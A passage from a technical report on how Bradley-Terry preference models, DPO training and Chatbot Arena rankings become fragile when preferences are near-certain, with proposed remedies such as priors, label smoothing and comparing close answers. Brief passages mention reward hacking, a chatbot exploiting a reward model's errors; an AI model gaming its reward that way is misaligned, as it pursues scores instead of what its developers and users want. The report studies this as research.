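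They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta with 8 billion parameters, three times on each dataset, with a different random seed each time. There were six possible orders of the animals and 21 settings for each order, so a full set comes to 378 trained chatbots. They asked each chatbot 200 times whether it preferred cats or birds, and 200 times whether it preferred dogs or birds, and treated the frequency of each answer as a preference probability. They repeated the experiment with zephyr-7b-alpha, which has 7 billion parameters.

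Both chatbots' learned preferences shifted from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. According to Xu and Kankanhalli's slides, the preference between dogs and birds could change a lot while the preference between cats and birds hardly changed. As a control, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama on data in which dogs and cats were evenly matched. The preference for dogs over birds then rose roughly in proportion to the preference for cats over birds.

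The control fits the Bradley-Terry model well. If dogs and cats have the same score, the model predicts that dogs beat birds just as often as cats do. If dogs beat cats 99% of the time, it predicts that dogs never beat birds when cats never do, but that dogs beat birds 84% of the time when cats do so 5% of the time, 92% when cats do so 10% of the time, and 99% when cats do so 50% of the time.

Nearly all of the predicted rise therefore falls between the first two settings, 0 and 0.05. The amplification factor for a change in the preference for cats over birds is almost 99 just above zero, but it drops to 2.8 at 0.05 and below 1 at about 0.09. Only two of the 21 settings, 0 and 0.05, are below that point, and the best-fitting score gap at 0 is infinite, so the experiment could detect a jump but could hardly measure its steepness.

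The 200 questions are also too few to measure very small probabilities. A chatbot that chooses cats over birds 1% of the time would choose cats about twice in 200 answers, and one that does so 0.1% of the time usually wouldn't choose them at all. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the first would choose dogs over birds half the time and the second only 9% of the time. So two chatbots could appear to have the same preference between cats and birds even when the difference between them is large enough to matter.

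### Shifts in the wrong place

Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large shifts occurred outside the M-sensitive regions. They suggest the chatbots' existing biases or difficulties in training may have caused them, and leave the question to later work. They argue that these shifts don't contradict their conclusions, because their analysis concerns the preferences a model ends up with, not how it acquired them.

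That defends the theorem, which is a mathematical result about models that follow the chain rule. It is less convincing as a defence of the experiment, which was meant to test whether chatbots behave like such models. If large shifts also occur where the theory predicts small ones, a large shift is weak evidence that the theory explains it.

The way DPO works is another possible explanation. With β at 0.1, a fully trained chatbot's odds of giving one answer instead of another are its original odds multiplied by the tenth power of the preference odds. If 60% of the examples favour cats over birds, the preference odds are 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. A chatbot that started with no preference would then choose cats 98% of the time. If 40% of the examples favoured cats, it would choose them 2% of the time.

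A moderate change in the data, from 40% to 60%, can reverse a chatbot's answers about a pair it was trained on, even if the data contain no strong preferences. The experiment treats the frequency of a chatbot's answers as the preference probability in the Bradley-Terry formula, but they are different quantities. The table shows both for dogs against birds, assuming that the chatbot had no preference at first and that each animal's score stays the same across questions.

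| Cats over birds in the data | Predicted preference for dogs over birds, if dogs beat cats 99% of the time | Fully trained chatbot's answers | Predicted preference for dogs over birds, if dogs and cats are even | Fully trained chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | above 0.999 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 0.985 | above 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
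| 0.60 | 0.993 | above 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The real chatbots probably stopped well short of this ideal, since they saw the data only once. But incomplete training could also move the jump. Suppose a chatbot had learned that dogs lead cats by only 1 point instead of 4.6. Its preference between dogs and birds would then reverse when its probability of preferring cats to birds reached 0.27, rather than the 0.01 that the data imply.

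Checking this would require knowing how strongly each chatbot preferred dogs to cats after training. Xu and Kankanhalli describe asking about the other two pairs but not this one, although their argument depends on this preference being nearly certain. Two hundred questions would also have been too few to reliably distinguish a probability of 0.99 from 0.999.

They consider the training settings unimportant for reproducing the result, because the sensitivity should arise whenever a chatbot has strong preferences. But one of those settings, β, affects how sharply a chatbot's answers respond to the data, so repeating the experiment with a different β could produce a noticeably different curve even if the theory is correct.

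### What the control does establish

The control is better evidence than the main experiment for one step in the argument. Each pair of animals had its own question, and the chain rule holds exactly only within one prompt, so DPO's formula did not require a dog to have the same score in "dog or cat?" as in "dog or bird?". A chatbot could have learned the two trained pairs perfectly and still answered the third question in any way.

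In Xu and Kankanhalli's control, Llama's preference between dogs and birds followed its preference between cats and birds. This suggests that Llama carried something like a score for each animal from one question to the next, which is necessary for the effect to arise. The control does not show how precisely Llama did this, and Xu and Kankanhalli did not run it with any other model. For zephyr, they have no comparison to support their conclusion that strong preferences caused the shifts.

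Both chatbots are also small models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The most similar later experiment is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained three language models on political material mixed in eleven proportions, using five sequences of training methods and three random seeds. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. However, the researchers compared the seeds on questions the training had covered, so the result does not show how stable a model's inferred preferences are.

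### A reworded reply about poison

The second experiment used the Nemotron reward model without further training. Xu and Kankanhalli took two answers from hh-rlhf to a user who asked for a poison that would make someone ill without killing them. The rater had chosen the reply "Why do you want to know this?" (answer i) over a long reply that tried to help (answer k).

The researchers then wrote two new answers, one by adding "I'm not sure I want to tell you" to answer i and the other by shortening answer k to a vague suggestion about cordials or poisonous herbs. The shortened version, answer j, is still bad but much less harmful than k. The table gives the probability that each version of the good answer would be preferred to each bad one, with its lead in points.

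| | Against the long bad answer, k | Against the short bad answer, j |
|---|---|---|
| Original good answer | 0.9993 (7.25 points ahead) | 0.9526 (3.00 points ahead) |
| Reworded good answer | 0.9820 (4.00 points ahead) | 0.4378 (0.25 points behind) |

The rewording lowered the first probability by less than 0.02 and the second by more than 0.5, about 30 times as much. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that the small difference between the near-certain preferences led the model to prefer the bad answer, j, to the reworded good one.

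The leads suggest a different explanation. The good answer's score fell by 3.25 points, and its lead over each bad answer fell by the same amount. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it would have given i and j the same scores without answer k. The comparison with k made a large change in the score look small, but it did not cause the reversal.

Rescaling the scores also shows that removing the near-certainty removes most of the amplification but not the reversal. With the score gaps divided by 2.8, as in the earlier comparison with the hh-rlhf raters, the good answer's probability against k would fall from 0.93 to 0.81, and its probability against j from 0.74 to 0.48. The second drop would be only about twice the first, but the model would still prefer the bad answer.

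The example does show that strong preferences can hide errors in the scores, even when they don't cause them. A developer who tested the model only on obvious pairs, such as the good answer against k, would see both versions pass with a probability of at least 0.98. The problem would appear only when the model compared the good answer with something less terrible.

The 3.25-point fall may not be entirely an error, because the added sentence makes the reply sound more grudging and some people might like it less. No raters judged the new answers, so the researchers assessed their quality themselves. Still, it is hard to defend ranking a reply that suggests poisonous herbs above one that withholds help, even by a quarter of a point.

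One example also doesn't show how common such reversals are. Xu and Kankanhalli set out to write a good answer that would beat k with a probability of about 0.98 and a bad answer that k would beat at most 2% of the time. These targets almost guarantee a close comparison between the two new answers. The researchers say such examples are not difficult to make, but do not report how many rewordings they tried or how often an ordinary rewording changes the score this much.

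### Larger tests of rewording

*reWordBench* (2025) tests rewording on a larger scale, applying 28 kinds of change to the questions and answers in RewardBench, including paraphrases meant to keep the meaning exactly the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which tests its own reward models on reWordBench, reports that the original study found large drops in accuracy even after minor edits. Some of the changes imitate everyday noise and may alter the meaning slightly, so not every drop is a mistake by the reward model.

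In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested an OpenAssistant reward model on rewritten answers from hh-rlhf. Making the answers sound more positive made the model more likely to disagree with the raters' choices. So the Nemotron example belongs to a known class of failures, in which changes in wording or tone move a reward model's scores more than they should.

These tests support the idea that scores contain sizeable errors, but they don't separate strong preferences from close ones, as the theory requires. An error of 3 points reverses any comparison in which the better answer leads by less than 3 points. This happens whether or not either answer also beats some third answer 99% of the time.

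Revel and colleagues' other results fit this account. On the original answers, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, even though hh-rlhf was part of its training data. Revel and colleagues also scored the pairs with an earlier version of the model, which had not yet trained on hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater's choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked wrongly.

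Revel and colleagues attribute many of the failures to ambiguous or noisy entries in the dataset. A modest scoring error is more likely to change the order of an ambiguous pair than of an obvious one. But some of the raters' choices may have been mistakes, in which case the reward model's ranking was correct.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the chatbots by the resulting scores. The site still used that model, with the scores converted to the range of chess-style Elo ratings, when *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined it.

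Xu and Kankanhalli say their findings are also relevant to Chatbot Arena, but they did not test it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked a related question: how few votes could one remove from this kind of leaderboard and still change which chatbot came first?

Testing every possible set of votes to remove is impractical. Chatbot Arena's dataset of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion different pairs of votes, and far more sets of three or four. Huang and colleagues therefore used a shortcut from statistics: they fitted the scores once, then used the slope of the fit to estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two chatbots' scores. They removed the votes with the largest estimated effect, fitted the model again and checked whether the order had changed. They started with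 the chatbots whose scores were closest, and the whole check took less than three minutes on a laptop.

Because they refitted the model, every change of order they report is real. They may have missed smaller sets of votes that would also work, particularly where several votes matter only in combination. (Their printed formula for a vote's effect also contains an extra factor of p(1 − p), which does not follow from their general definition and would understate the effect of surprising results. If they used it in the calculation, they might have overlooked some influential votes, but the refitting still rules out false alarms.)

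Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to replace GPT-4-1106-preview with GPT-4-0125-preview in first place. The paper reverses the two models in some places, but the order given here fits the removed votes. Removing one vote was enough to change which models were in the top ten, and the same was true of the top twenty.

Huang and colleagues applied the same method to other leaderboards and to two sports:

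| Data | Who or what decided each result | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
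| MT-Bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | Matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These results are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader never changed. The ranking is therefore fairly stable when votes are lost by accident, but it depends on a few particular votes.

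LMArena also publishes ranks that account for sampling error by letting chatbots share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. These ranks are only slightly more robust. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed which chatbots were in first place.

### Why MT-Bench holds up better

MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations written to separate strong chatbots from weak ones. Most of its judges were graduate students, while Chatbot Arena relies on visitors to the site to ask the questions and judge the answers. Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench is probably more stable because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions.

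The number of chatbots may also matter. MT-Bench compares only six, so its top two could be further apart than two neighbouring versions of GPT-4. In a small dataset, a similar percentage can also mean very few matches. Men's tennis is about as stable as MT-Bench in percentage terms, but removing only six matches changes its leader.

Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that narrow margins contribute to the rankings' sensitivity. When they removed every vote involving the runner-up on Chatbot Arena, the leader's closest remaining rival was further behind, and it took 38 votes to change the leader instead of two. When they removed the chatbots in second to fifth place, it took 63. That is still only about 0.1% of the votes, so a wider margin reduced the sensitivity but did not eliminate it. Across their datasets, chatbots with closer scores were generally easier to swap.

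### Whether the votes reveal the same mechanism

In both of the crucial votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a model ranked far below it. In one, a person asked how to make Python code that others could install and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer. In the other, a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's answer. Because the winners ranked so low, removing the two votes raised GPT-4-0125-preview's score enough to put it first.

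Huang and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers. It rated GPT-4's answer clearly better in both cases, and Vicuna's answer breaks off mid-sentence. The votes may well have been careless. But the method selects the votes that do most to keep a chatbot out of first place, so it would tend to find surprising defeats even if every voter had been careful.

These upsets resemble the reversals in the earlier examples, which had a large influence because they were surprising. On a leaderboard, however, even the most surprising loss affects a chatbot's score less than twice as much as a loss in an even match.

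A vote between two close rivals can change the gap between their scores about as much as a loss to a far weaker opponent would, if both rivals have received similar numbers of votes. It moves each score only about half as far as that loss would, but it raises one and lowers the other. The single vote that decided tenth place was of this kind, a win for Gemini Pro over Mixtral, the chatbot ranked just below it.

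The change is also much smaller than in the earlier example with 100 judgements on each side, where changing a single judgement could move the prediction from 0.67 to 1. Suppose a chatbot has won 750 of its 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Removing two of its losses raises its score by about 0.008 points. If it had been level with a rival, its predicted chance of beating that rival would rise from 0.500 to 0.502. That can be enough to change the ranking, because the chatbot with the higher score ranks first however small the gap.

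Basketball provides further evidence that strong preferences are not necessary for fragility. Hardly any team beats another 99% of the time over its whole history, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes which team ranks first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best teams, like the best chatbots, are too close in strength for the ranking to separate them reliably.

In the leaderboard result, as in Xu and Kankanhalli's theory, the order of a close pair depends on evidence about other pairs. But in the theory, the only link between the close pair is two near-certain preferences that almost cancel. On Chatbot Arena, the leading chatbots face many opponents of varying strength, including each other, so the scores at the top do not depend on a single lopsided comparison.

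## What makes the predictions less fragile, and at what cost?

Xu and Kankanhalli write that a developer can either model strong preferences faithfully and accept fragile predictions about other pairs, or weaken the strong preferences and get steadier predictions. They suggest faithful modelling for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain. They suggest weakening the strong preferences for a general-purpose model, which will meet many pairs of answers that nobody has compared. They did not test either option.

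The advice is reasonable when the data are fixed. But the fragile predictions come from inferring a close preference from two strong ones. A developer who can still collect judgements can avoid that inference without weakening any preference. Remedies that change the data therefore tend to lose less than those that change the training.

### Capping strong preferences

Ordinary training treats each recorded choice as certain. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with a lower number, such as 0.95, and the target of 0 with 0.05. Even if i beats k in every judgement, the best-fitting probability is then 0.95, so i leads by 2.9 points instead of infinitely many. The maximum amplification factor is about 5 at 0.95, compared with 25 at 0.99.

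The cap also nearly erases real differences between strong preferences. A true probability p becomes 0.05 + 0.9p, so 0.99 becomes 0.941 and 0.9999 becomes 0.950. The corresponding leads shrink from 4.6 and 9.2 points to 2.8 and 2.9. As a result, the model scores an answer that people choose once in 100 judgements almost the same as one that they choose once in 10,000, and it barely separates a rare exception from a near-absolute prohibition.

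This can affect what a chatbot learns, because reinforcement learning maximizes the average score. Suppose a change in behaviour raises the score of ordinary answers by 0.1 points but also produces a few forbidden ones. If each forbidden answer loses 9.2 points, the change raises the average only when fewer than about 1% of answers are forbidden. If each loses 2.9 points, the limit is about 3%.

Smoothing can also make a prediction stable but wrong. If i beats k with probability 0.9999 and j beats k with probability 0.99, the chain rule gives 0.99 for i over j. After smoothing, it gives 0.54, and collecting more judgements does not correct this. Smoothing has the same effect on the probabilities as raters pressing the wrong button 5% of the time, so the developer is adding a known error to limit the effect of unknown ones. That may be worth doing if the data could not distinguish 0.99 from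 0.9999 anyway.

Some newer methods try to restrain only the strong preferences. *ξ-DPO* (2026) normalizes the scores to keep them within fixed limits and leaves out pairs that the model already separates well. Like IPO and the other finite-target methods described earlier, it also sets a target for the gap between scores.

Another approach varies β, the strength of DPO's penalty, from pair to pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) cites earlier findings that easy pairs, where one answer is much better, need a high β to prevent overfitting, while hard pairs need a low one. However, using a different β for each pair can distort the comparison between two good answers. Suppose answer i scores 4.6 points above answer k, with a β of 0.12 for that pair, and answer j scores 3.9 points above k, with a β of 0.10. A chatbot that fits both pairs exactly raises the log-odds of i over k by about 38 and those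 of j over k by about 39. It therefore shifts towards j relative to i, although i has the higher score.

### Discounting or rechecking reversals

Since a strong preference depends on a few reversals, a developer might try to find the mistaken ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is an attempt to make DPO robust to reversed labels. It measures agreement between the model and a rater as the model's probability for the rater's choice minus its probability for the other answer. If the model gives i a 0.99 chance of beating k, a rater's choice of k has an agreement of −0.98.

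A mistaken judgement and a sincere minority opinion have the same agreement, so agreement alone cannot distinguish them. Any method that gives less weight to judgements with low agreement will also discount some sincere minority opinions, which makes the preference stronger. This has the opposite effect to label smoothing and can make predictions about other pairs more fragile.

Rechecking has the same weakness if a different person does it. Suppose 1% of people sincerely prefer k to i, and 100 of 10,000 judgements are reversals. If the developer shows those 100 pairs to new raters and accepts their answers, about 99 will switch to i, and the recorded preference will rise from 0.99 to 0.9999. Asking the original raters again would be better, because they would usually correct a slip but keep an answer they meant.

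### Priors, which fade as judgements accumulate

A prior is an assumption the developer makes about the scores before seeing any judgements, usually that very large gaps are unlikely. The simplest version adds half an imaginary judgement to each side of every pair. An answer that wins all 100 of its comparisons then has odds of 100.5 to 0.5, or a lead of 5.3 points. A common alternative assumes the scores follow a bell curve around zero and penalizes each score in proportion to its square.

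The table gives each method's predicted probability that i beats j in the earlier example, where j has beaten k in 98 of 100 judgements. The last row gives the prediction each method approaches with unlimited judgements if i's true probability of winning is 0.9999 against k and 0.99 against j.

| Times i beat k in 100 judgements | No remedy | Half a judgement added to each side | Bell-curve prior, standard deviation 2 points | Bell-curve prior, standard deviation 1 point | Label smoothing at 0.95 |
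|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited judgements | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

With 100 judgements, a narrow prior steadies the prediction almost as much as smoothing does. With more data, the prior loses its influence and the model can learn how strong the preference is. If half a judgement is added to each side, an undefeated answer's lead grows from 5.3 points after 100 wins to 7.6 after 1,000. A prior is therefore the better choice when the main worry is too little data, but it doesn't help with mistakes that stay equally frequent as the data grow.

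A prior that is too narrow pulls all the answers towards the same score until there are enough judgements to overcome it. In simulations with 500 options and a fifth of all pairs compared, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a weak prior gave slightly smaller errors than no prior (*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, 2023). They conjecture that the best prior is as wide as the real spread of scores, but a developer usually doesn't know that spread.

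### A limit on what one judgement can change

The same paper proves that a bell-curve prior limits the influence of any single judgement. Fageot and colleagues work with a family of models in which a judgement, r, can be a grade as well as a plain choice. It might run from −1 (j is much better) to 1 (i is much better). The probability of a judgement is proportional to

f(r) × exp(r × (s_i − s_j))

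where f describes how people judge two equally good options. If r can only be −1 or 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with each unit of score worth two of the points used so far.

With the prior, there is always exactly one best-fitting set of scores, and all of them are finite. Fageot and colleagues' second theorem says that if an option does better in one of its comparisons and nothing else changes, its score rises. Their third covers outliers. Adding, removing or changing one judgement moves the whole list of scores by at most

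4√2 × r_max × σ²

where r_max is the largest possible judgement and σ² is the variance of the prior. The distance moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the scores.

The theorem requires a separate score for each option and a limit on the grade r. In versions of the model without that limit, one extreme grade can move the scores arbitrarily far. The paper also assumes that each pair is compared at most once, but the same reasoning applies to repeated judgements. The prior gives the training penalty a minimum curvature, so a judgement with a limited grade can move the best-fitting scores only a limited distance.

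The limit is loose. With a standard deviation of 1 and plain choices, it is about 5.7 units, or 11 points. In the table's column for a prior of 2 points, which uses the same model, turning one loss into a win moves the three scores by less than 1 point in total. To lower the limit itself to 0.1 units, the developer would need a standard deviation of about 0.13, which would greatly shrink most real differences.

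The theorem also concerns scores, and the fitted scores still satisfy the chain rule. If the model learns a probability of 0.99 despite the prior, the amplification factor can still reach 25. But the prior makes it harder for a few judgements to produce a probability that high.

### Why the guarantees weaken in a language model

A model with a separate score for each option gives zero to any option nobody has compared. Reward models avoid this by computing scores from shared features, but the guarantees can then fail.

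*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single feature. Suppose the feature is politeness, answer i has one unit of it, answer j has two, and a rater prefers i. The model can account for this only by lowering the value of politeness, which lowers i's score as well as j's. A third answer with no politeness keeps its score, so i falls behind it despite winning a comparison that didn't include it.

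Some sets of features provably rule out this fragility. One such set gives each option a category, such as the channel that published a video, and a score of its own. Random features usually rule it out when there are many features for each option, but seldom do when options greatly outnumber features. Reward models seem closer to the second case, since Hong and colleagues found that tens of thousands of judgements relied on a few dozen shared features.

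*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower result for DPO. If training has settled at a well-defined minimum, adding a judgement that favours i over k with a very small weight does not shrink i's lead over k. The theorem does not cover IPO, because IPO pulls a gap that is already too wide back towards its target. Even under DPO, i's score can fall if k's falls further. In tests on six Llama models, the chosen answer's score sometimes fell after a training step.

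The fragile predictions in this report involve a different pair, i and j. Ideally, a judgement for i over k would raise i's lead over every other answer, including j. Bareilles and colleagues prove that this happens in models with separate scores, but consider it unlikely to hold for language models. So in a language model, a change in one strong preference may move another prediction in an unexpected direction as well as by an unexpected amount.

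### Spending judgements on close pairs

Choosing better comparisons can remove much of the fragility with almost no downside. Suppose a developer can collect 200 judgements, and i and j are equally good answers that each beat k with probability 0.99. The developer could compare each with k 100 times, or compare each with k 50 times and use the other 100 judgements to compare i with j.

| | Standard error of the gap between i and j | Standard error of i's lead over k |
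|---|---|---|
| 100 judgements of each against k | 1.42 points | 1.01 points |
| 50 of each against k, and 100 of i against j | 0.20 points | 1.01 points |

The second plan measures the close preference seven times as precisely, with almost no loss of precision on the strong one. Once i and j are known to be nearly level, each judgement of j against k is also evidence about i, so j's 50 judgements replace the 50 that i lost.

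The difficulty is that the developer has to know which answers are close before paying for the comparisons. Adaptive methods estimate this as results come in. Jayasinghe and colleagues keep a range of plausible scores for every essay and choose the pair whose comparison should be most informative. At low and moderate noise, the best of their rules for recovering a ranking was based on how uncertain each pair's predicted outcome is. Such a rule tends to avoid lopsided comparisons, whose outcomes are already predictable. At the highest noise levels, they got better results with a rule that favours comparisons that should separate the essays' scores more clearly.

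Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning from Bramley, a researcher in educational assessment, that adaptive selection can make scores look more reliable than they are. Earlier results determine which pairs people see next, so the judgements are no longer independent. The proof by Jayasinghe and colleagues that the scores converge relies on choosing some pairs at random.

Longer rankings also let raters compare good answers with each other. Xu and Kankanhalli warn that they cost more to collect. Each ranking does, but it is less clear that the same amount of information costs more. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of four equally good answers gives about as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons, and the rater reads four answers instead of nearly eight. Whether that saves money depends on how much harder people find it to order four answers than to pick the better of two. Any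 saving also requires the four answers to be close in quality, for the reasons given earlier.

### Asking how much better an answer is

Raters can also say how much better the chosen answer is, which helps most when its lead is large. In Fageot and colleagues' model for continuous grades, f is uniform, so people comparing two equally good answers are equally likely to give any grade from −1 to 1. The probability that a rater favours answer i still follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, but the size of the grade adds information. For large leads, the information in a plain choice falls exponentially with the lead, while that in a grade falls only as the inverse square of the lead.

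The effect on the number of judgements is large. This table shows how many comparisons with k each good answer needs to match 100 direct plain choices between i and j.

| Probability that i, and likewise j, beats k | Plain choices per side | Graded judgements per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 560 | 320 |
| 0.99 | 5,050 | 1,060 |
| 0.999 | 50,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.9999 | 500,000 | 4,200 |

These figures are based on the assumption that people use the whole scale as the model predicts, but real raters may give the top grade to anything clearly better. Tournesol, a project that asks volunteers which videos a recommender should promote, uses a scale with 21 steps. Simulations by Fageot and colleagues suggest that finer scales reduce the error. The researchers describe 21 steps as a compromise between precision and keeping the number of choices manageable for users.

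Grades also change what a score means. Suppose everyone who compares i with k gives i a grade of 0.1, a slight but unanimous preference. The best-fitting lead is 0.3 points, from which the model predicts that only 57% of people favour i. The lead reflects how much better people think i is, but not that they all agree. Other predictions become steadier because slight preferences no longer look near-certain, but the model can't be used to predict how many people will choose each answer.

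Different people may also mean different things by "much better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids a numerical scale by showing the rater two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. Training then uses the model's score gap for the weaker preference as a lower bound on the gap for the stronger one. It sets no upper bound, so it doesn't by itself stop strong preferences from growing.

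A developer can also collect ratings of single answers alongside comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes a model that combines the two and proves that a better rating never lowers an answer's score. Ratings put i and j on a common scale, so the model doesn't need an extreme answer to link them. If a rating places an answer to within about 1 point (one standard deviation), one rating each of i and j provides as much information about the gap between them as the 200 comparisons with k.

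However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that models trained on detailed ratings often perform poorly because high-quality data is scarce. They trained one network on comparisons and ratings of several qualities together. The ratings made the comparison scores harder to exploit on unfamiliar kinds of data, and a 7-billion-parameter model did better at rating than a 70-billion-parameter baseline. They tested whether a chatbot could exploit the reward model's errors, which is related to fragility but doesn't measure it.

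*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces each answer's single score with a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that answer i is preferred to answer j is the chance that a rating drawn for i is higher than one drawn for j. An answer can be preferred to a terrible one almost every time without an extreme score, because its ratings only have to be higher. Moving 1% of i's probability from one rating to another changes any prediction about i by at most one percentage point.

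This removes the chain rule and the link it forced between p_ik and p_ij. The model then needs other evidence about where i and j belong on the scale, which labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" can supply. Adding these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size. Accuracy measures only how often the model picks the right answer, not whether its probabilities are steadier. The steadier probabilities follow from the formula, and the paper did not test them directly.

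### Showing when a prediction is undetermined

If raters have compared i and j only with k, a developer may do better to keep the original prediction and report how uncertain it is. For example, if i won 99 of 100 judgements against k and j won 98 of 100, the model gives i a 0.67 probability of beating j, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.96.

One way to obtain such a range is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seeds or training data. If their predictions for a pair are far apart, there is probably too little data to determine the preference. Ensembles that vary only the seed can miss much of the uncertainty, because every member learns from the same few reversals. Training each member on judgements redrawn at random, with replacement, from the record captures more of it. If i has lost once in 100 judgements, about 37% of the members will be trained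 on records in which i never loses.

Redrawing cannot reveal an error that runs through the whole record, such as a steady 1% of slips. Xu and Kankanhalli cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking (a chatbot exploiting the reward model's mistakes) but don't eliminate it. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training.

Bayesian models give a range directly, by combining a prior with the judgements to work out how plausible each set of scores is. For Jayasinghe and colleagues' essays, this produces a range of possible ranks as well as scores. For a large neural network, the calculation has to be approximate. *RewardUQ* found that the choice of method mattered less than the underlying network, which suggests that developers should check their ranges against fresh judgements.

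The range should be for the particular pair being compared. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a single measure of reliability for a whole set of scores, based on how widely the scores are spread compared with their uncertainty. It builds on an older measure, which defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Suppose there are equal numbers of good and bad answers, 4.6 points apart, and every score is uncertain by 1 point. Reliability on the older measure would be 0.84 out of 1, although you couldn't tell from the scores which of the good answers is best.

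Models that predict a range of ratings need similar care. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a wide range both as a sign of low confidence and as a way to represent disagreement among raters. Collecting more judgements would resolve the low confidence, but would only confirm that raters disagree. A developer who can't tell which is the cause should at least avoid treating the average rating as a firm result.

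Another check is Huang and colleagues' test for influential votes, which examines at most 900 pairs for a top ten among 100 options. The test can miss influential votes, so finding none does not prove that the order is safe.

If the developer can still reach raters, an undetermined pair is also the best one to ask them about. If raters compared i and j directly twenty times and split evenly, the interval would narrow from 0.15–0.96 to about 0.32–0.71.

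## What does this imply for treating a preference model as a stand-in for human values?

The remedies so far make a model's probabilities more stable or show how uncertain they are. But even an exact and stable probability doesn't show why people chose as they did, which is a problem for a developer who wants the model to represent what people value.

### Three meanings of 0.99

If i beats k with probability 0.99, that could mean any one person would choose i in 99 of 100 attempts, or that 99 people in 100 would always choose i and the last would always choose k. Developers also tend to treat the probability as a measure of how much better i is. The Bradley-Terry model gives i the same 4.6-point lead in every case.

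In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show that the same formula can describe either how consistently one rater chooses or how much raters agree with each other. In their main derivation, every rater is perfectly consistent, adding a personal bias to the true value of each answer and picking the higher total, so the probability measures how many people agree. But they note that the model can also be derived by treating each individual judgement as random.

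Asking the same people twice would help distinguish individuals who waver from a group that is divided. If each person chooses i at random 70% of the time, their two answers will match 58% of the time. If 70% of people always choose i and the rest never do, the answers will always match. When the preference for i is 99%, the match rates are 98% and 100%, so telling the two cases apart takes many repeats. A dataset with one judgement per pair can't distinguish them. The difference matters because someone who wavers may be content with either option, while any choice in a divided group goes against some people's preferences.

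A preference model can also fail to reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so both improvements raise the score by about the same amount. In training, a change that corrects two spelling mistakes but introduces one piece of dangerous advice would therefore count as an improvement.

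The probability that people prefer one answer to another rises with how much better the first one is, because large differences are easier to see than small ones. But once everyone can see which answer is better, the probability can barely rise further, however much worse the other answer gets. The probability is therefore least informative about how much is at stake when preferences are strong.

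### Paris, Rome and a dollar

An old example from choice theory, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, shows that the model can fail even when undisturbed. The psychologist Amos Tversky discussed the problem in 1972. Someone is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome and would choose each half the time. Given a choice between Paris and Paris plus a dollar, they nearly always take the extra dollar. Given a choice between Paris plus a dollar and Rome, they are still torn, because a dollar is too little to decide which city they prefer.

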